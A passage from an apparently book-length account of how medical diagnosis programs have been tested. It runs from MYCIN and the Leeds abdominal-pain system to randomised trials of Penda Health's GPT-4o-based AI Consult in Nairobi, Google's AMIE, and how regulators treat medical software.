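MYCIN reached step 4. Its blinded meningitis study went well, but the program never entered routine care, mostly for practical reasons. It covered only two kinds of infection, and a doctor had to type answers to dozens of questions into a terminal connected to a research computer. According to the chapter, users may reject a program that takes too much of their time, however good its advice. MYCIN's approval ratings had also stayed below the team's target for use on patients. By the time the plan appeared in the MYCIN book, the team was preparing to evaluate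 ONCOCIN, a later program for cancer treatment.

INTERNIST-1 also reached step 4, where its builders judged it too unreliable for the clinic. Under the plan, a program that fails there goes back to step 3. Miller and Myers kept correcting the knowledge base, but doctors could buy it as QMR years before the 1999 studies measured whether it improved their diagnoses.

### Abdominal pain in Leeds

The Leeds program got much further than MYCIN, although it was far simpler. It calculated the probability of each of seven conditions, including appendicitis and "non-specific" pain that needs no surgery.

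In 1971 de Dombal's team tried its diagnostic program on 304 patients admitted with sudden abdominal pain. They entered what the registrar, a surgeon in training, had found on first seeing each patient, and kept the program's answer from the surgeons. The program was right in 279 cases (91.8%), compared with 77.0% for the registrars and 79.6% for the most senior surgeon to see each patient. Eight patients had conditions the program did not cover, and the team, unlike INTERNIST-1's builders, counted these cases as failures.

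In a longer trial with 552 patients, the program did about equally well, but the surgeons improved as the trial went on. The share of inflamed appendices that burst before the operation fell from 36% to 4%. After the trial ended in August 1972, the share rose back towards its old level. The trial had apparently improved care, but possibly through the extra attention to each patient rather than the computer's calculations.

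The Leeds group then took the program to eight British hospitals. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, compared 4,075 patients from before it arrived with 12,662 from afterwards:

| | Before | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis correct after tests and consultation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Inflamed appendices that had burst before surgery | 23.7% | 11.5% |
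| Decisions that delayed necessary surgery by a day or endangered the patient | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

Operations that found nothing needing emergency surgery fell from 313 a year to 174. The difference in deaths could easily be chance, but the fall in the rate of burst appendices is harder to dismiss. A hospital can lower that rate without preventing any bursts if it removes more appendices that are only mildly inflamed, because this increases the denominator. This explains little of the fall here, because burst appendices also fell by about half as a share of all the patients.

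### The computer or the form

Besides the computer, the hospitals had a structured form on which doctors recorded a set list of symptoms and signs, and some doctors also received regular feedback on their own accuracy. Adams and colleagues knew that the form and feedback could obscure the computer's effect, so in four of the hospitals they divided 112 doctors into groups with different combinations of the three aids. The form alone raised the accuracy of first diagnoses from 45.7% to 56.7%. Accuracy reached 64.8% with the form and the computer, and with feedback as well, every hospital averaged at least 68%.

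On these figures, the form accounts for 11 of the 19 points gained by doctors who had both the form and the computer. This is plausible because the form prompts a tired junior doctor to ask about every symptom. The computer still seems to have added something, but how much is hard to tell. Doctors personally ran it in only 44.5% of the cases where they were supposed to get its advice, and a research assistant ran it in another 30%.

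Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, accepted that patients had done better but credited much of the improvement to the forms and some to the feedback. Sutton recommended working on those and dropping the computer. In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989), Sutton also tested the program, which had been more accurate than senior surgeons in Leeds, on 6,962 cases from three Scottish hospitals. It was right in 48% to 59% of cases, and an amended version was right in 56% to 62%. Ordinary hospital doctors were right in 65%.

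Such a drop seems to be common. Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, pooled studies of many such tools and compared their diagnostic odds ratios. This ratio is the odds that a tool flags a patient who has the disease, divided by the odds that it flags one who does not. It was 8.2 times as high at the hospital where a tool was developed as at an independent one. A tool that is right for 90% of patients with the disease and 90% of those without it has a ratio of 9 × 9, or 81. Dividing that by 8.2 leaves about 10, the ratio of a tool that is right for about 76% of each group. Tools also did better when their own developers ran the evaluation.

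Liu and colleagues found only one randomised trial that met their standards for measuring effects on care. It had 5,193 patients and four groups of doctors. Doctors without a decision tool admitted 42.8% of their patients to hospital, compared with 34.2% to 38.5% for the three groups with some form of support. The trial found no clear difference in burst appendices or unnecessary operations. It was smaller than the 1986 study and could have missed a real benefit. But because it was randomised, changes over time should not have biased the comparison, so its results weaken the case that the program itself prevented burst appendices.

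The forms were also cheap. Liu and colleagues estimated that a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times as cost-effective as a computer program, although that range depends heavily on their assumptions. Many hospitals had already stopped using the computer by then. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) reports that seven health districts in north-west England tried the system in 1987, and only two still used it routinely a year later.

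### Real patients, entered by their own doctors

QMR's builders in Pittsburgh set up a consultation service that ran the program on difficult cases for the doctors treating them. Entering a case took so long that the service could not have handled every patient on a ward. By 1992 they were preparing a randomised trial that would measure length of stay, tests ordered and hospital charges. The Mayo Clinic tried DXplain on a teaching hospital service, and researchers reported lower costs for patients who were hard to diagnose. They compared these patients with earlier ones, so the result has the same weakness as the Leeds study.

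Few studies of diagnostic programs measured anything beyond the diagnosis. Among those that Riches and colleagues reviewed, four examined the tests doctors requested and two examined cost. In one study, doctors added at least one significant test in 9.3% of cases after consulting Isabel, though this figure doesn't show whether the added tests helped patients.

One of the most realistic early studies tested the Heart Disease Program, which based its diagnoses on a model of how the heart and circulation work. Fraser, Long and Naimi (2003), in *Evaluation of a Cardiac Diagnostic Program in a Typical Clinical Setting*, had six doctors at a Boston teaching hospital enter data on their own patients. Each doctor submitted a list of diagnoses before seeing the program's. For 114 patients, a researcher later worked out the final diagnoses from the records. The program's lists included 53.0% of these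 diagnoses, and the doctors' lists included 34.8%.

The program named about 11 diagnoses per patient, though, and only about a quarter were right, compared with more than half of the doctors'. In the study's first stage, the doctors listed two diagnoses on average and covered 19% of a patient's final diagnoses, while the program covered 53%. Fraser and colleagues then asked for fuller lists. The doctors in the second stage, most of them new to the study, listed about four diagnoses and covered 54%, compared with 60% for the program. The program's lead shrank from 34 points to 7, probably in large part because the doctors listed more diagnoses.

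Entering a case took a median of 15 minutes, which Fraser and colleagues thought was probably the biggest obstacle to routine use. The doctors said the program had suggested useful ideas in 23 of 83 responses but had solved a difficult diagnostic question in only one. The study did not measure whether these ideas changed a diagnosis or treatment. Fraser and colleagues described the study as an early field trial and called for a randomised trial with patients' outcomes as the final measure.

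### AI Consult in Nairobi

An LLM tool has since had a trial of that kind. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o as the officer fills in the patient's record. It then shows a green tick, a yellow bell that the officer can open or ignore, or a red warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer has to write these notes anyway, so nobody has to enter the case a second time.

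Penda's early steps had been somewhat like the MYCIN team's. It first used a rule-based system. Along with other improvements, this raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to more than 90%, but the system covered only some common conditions. In 2024 Penda introduced an LLM that gave advice on request. Penda's own staff reviewed 100 cases and found no unsafe answers, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, so Penda rebuilt it to run automatically.

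Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied its introduction at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave AI Consult to about half of its clinicians, and the study covered nearly 40,000 visits from January to April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The error rates below, for the main period from March, follow from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report:

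| Visits with an error in | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | about 28% | about 19% | 32% |
| Tests | about 35% | about 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | about 35% | about 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | about 57% | about 49% | 13% |

The raters found a treatment error in about half of all visits, but this figure should be read with caution because they disagreed a great deal about what counted as an error. Their kappa was 0.22, close to the 0.18 of MYCIN's judges. Random disagreement of this kind would not favour either group, so the reduction in errors is probably real, at least in the records.

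How much the care improved is less certain. The physicians could judge only what the clinicians had written, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, their notes were about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. A longer note can make the same treatment look more justified. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also rated the records, and its ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to write notes that satisfy an LLM.

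As in the Leeds trial, the software may not account for all of the improvement. During the first month, clinicians left many red warnings unresolved, and AI Consult made no clear difference to errors in diagnosis or treatment. Penda then began coaching the clinicians who had the tool, told each of them how often they left red warnings unresolved, and ranked them against their colleagues. The reductions in the table come from this later period, so they may be partly due to the coaching and feedback, which clinicians without the tool did not get. A third group with coaching and feedback but no AI would have helped separate the effects, much as the extra groups did in 1986.

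Patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered. Patients' behaviour was a poor guide to quality. They were less likely to seek care elsewhere when raters thought their medicines were inappropriate (7.9%) than when all their medicines were appropriate (12.3%), probably because they had got the drugs they wanted.

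Staff filed 12 safety reports, and a review found none in which AI Consult had caused harm. One patient died in each group, and AI Consult had generated red warnings for both. In the group without access to the tool, it ran in the background and the clinician could not see its warnings. In the group with access, an infant with low oxygen died early in the rollout, when red warnings did not appear reliably. A test of the model's answers alone would have counted both cases as successes.

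OpenAI made the model, paid for the study, helped to analyse it and selected the physicians who rated the records, so an independent test was important.

### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

That test began four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics with 103 clinical officers. Researchers from Kenya and Britain led the trial, and some Penda staff took part. They followed patients for 14 days, and experts decided which patients had experienced treatment failure.

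Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinical officer had AI Consult and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that AI Consult prevents treatment failure.

It may seem odd that the raw figures slightly favour the group without AI and the adjusted ones favour AI. The likely reason is that the two groups saw different shares of their patients at each clinic. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. An invented example shows how this can reverse a result:

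| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 failures in 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 in 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 in 500 (0.8%) | 11 in 1,100 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 34 in 1,500 (2.3%) | 27 in 1,500 (1.8%) |

In this example, AI does better at each clinic but worse overall because more of its patients come from the clinic with sicker patients. Adjustment compares patients within the same clinic. In the real trial, Agweyu and colleagues estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

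The written records again looked better. Among 2,000 that experts reviewed, those from officers with AI Consult were more likely to contain an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But the researchers found little change in the specific decisions they checked. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a high fever in the AI group and 79% in the other. Those with AI Consult were no better at starting treatment for high blood pressure or detecting malnutrition. These results strengthen the suspicion that AI Consult improved the notes more than the care, although some of these groups were small.

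Experts also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed the advice completely in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, unlike Penda in the earlier study. Some officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult during that study and may have kept good habits learned from it. Both the lack of incentives and these habits would make a real benefit harder to detect.

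There were 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital stays and six deaths), and an independent review linked none of them to AI Consult. This is reassuring but cannot rule out rare harm. Agweyu and colleagues report a calculation that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. The LLM itself cost about four US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, so even a small benefit might justify its cost.

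### AMIE before real patients

The clinical officers decided what to do with AI Consult's advice, and patients never saw it. Google's AMIE has talked to patients directly. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, it took histories by text chat from people with urgent concerns at an academic primary care clinic and told them what their condition might be.

AMIE's lists of diagnoses and treatment plans were of similar overall quality to those of the primary care doctors, although it had no access to the patients' medical records. It also did well when researchers checked its suggestions against diagnoses established by later tests. Patients and clinicians liked it. These results make it less likely that AMIE's success with actors depended on the cases being invented.

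A feasibility study roughly matches the fifth of the MYCIN team's steps. It can show that patients will talk to the program and that nothing obvious goes wrong under supervision, but not whether patients get better sooner. People who already have an appointment also have a doctor to catch AMIE's mistakes, unlike the husband typing at home about his wife's headache. Agweyu and colleagues cite two other randomised trials of LLM chatbots from 2026, one on the move from primary to specialist care and one on a primary care chatbot designed with a local community, so larger tests with patients are possible.

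### Which products regulators treat as devices

In the United States, Britain and the European Union, whether the law treats software as a medical device depends mainly on whether its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. A maker's claims about a product can therefore affect which rules apply, even if people use the product for something else.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some decision support software for health professionals. The exemption covers only software that does not analyse medical images or signals and that lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. Under guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA generally does not enforce device rules on software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets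 the other conditions.

MYCIN might well have qualified for the exemption, since a doctor could read its rules. It is less clear that a doctor can review the basis for an LLM's advice. The reasons an LLM gives may not be what produced its advice, and in the CORA experiment citations often seemed to make wrong answers more convincing. So the exemption relies on checking that doctors do only moderately well.

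The exemption does not cover software for patients. A symptom checker sold to diagnose disease is a device, though the FDA does not enforce the device rules for many low-risk products. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health supports medical care and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and this stated purpose helps keep it outside those rules. A user who asks whether chest pain is serious may not notice the distinction between supporting care and diagnosing.

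The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), also considers intended purpose. In its view, a general-purpose LLM is unlikely to be a medical device if the developer makes no medical claims, but likely to be one if the developer adapts or markets it for medical use. Makers can largely certify products in the lowest risk class themselves, as Babylon did with its symptom checker. The EU is stricter with medical device software, which normally needs approval from an outside body before sale if it informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The EU's AI Act adds further duties for such products, but these do not yet apply.

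### Who hears about harm

Makers of medical devices must report serious incidents involving products on the market to the FDA, the MHRA or the authorities in EU countries. US hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices. Patients and doctors can report problems through MedWatch in the United States and the Yellow Card scheme in Britain. Since June 2025, makers selling in Great Britain have had stronger duties to look for problems themselves.

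These duties do not apply to a chatbot that is not a device. Its maker may still collect complaints and read conversations, but device law does not require it to publish what it finds. Users may never realise the advice was wrong. If the husband's chatbot suggests flu and his wife dies of meningitis, her doctors may not know he asked it.

Even a good reporting system misses a great deal. Any member of Penda's staff could file a safety report, but they filed only 12 over nearly 40,000 visits, or about one per 3,300. Agweyu and colleagues followed up fewer than 10,000 patients and recorded 33 hospital stays and deaths. The two counts cover different things, since many hospital stays have nothing to do with poor care, but voluntary reporting cannot replace following a defined group of patients. For a consumer chatbot, people outside the company cannot easily find out how many patients used it.

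### Release before the middle steps

Penda went from its first LLM version to the end of a randomised trial in about 18 months, which shows that a clinic can still follow most of the old plan quickly. By contrast, companies that make consumer chatbots test the advice with benchmarks and panels of physicians, which belongs to step 4, and then release the product to the public. Other people do much of the work of steps 5 to 7 afterwards. ChatGPT Health, for example, reached users before any outsider had published a test of it.

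QMR also went on sale before anyone had shown that it helped its users. But its users were clinicians, and its slowness limited how many patients it could affect. A chatbot can reach millions of people before a trial enrolls its first patient.

One reason makers release a product before a trial is that people already use a less specialized one. Enormous numbers of people were asking ChatGPT about their health, so OpenAI could argue that a version designed for health questions would be safer than the general one. This is a good reason to improve the answers, but it does not show that the new product is safer, which a trial would test.

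If every new model needed its own trial, patients would also always be using an outdated model. Agweyu and colleagues finished enrolling patients in July 2025 and published in 2026, by which time GPT-4o was several generations old. They describe their result as a benchmark for its time. A company could instead run one large trial of a product, then use fixed test cases to check that each new model does at least as well. This would not catch every change in how people respond to a new model, but it would be much better than having no trial.

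Korom and colleagues argue that models now do well enough on tests and that the main bottleneck is putting them to use. They see live deployment as the way to learn what tests on written cases miss. The clinics' experience supports this, since the slow responses and unreliable warnings appeared only after the rollout began. But Penda also gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians, so it could compare results with and without it. OpenAI limited the number of users when it launched ChatGPT Health. It could have chosen those users at random from the people who wanted access and, with everyone's consent, compared their emergency visits and missed diagnoses with those of the people still waiting.
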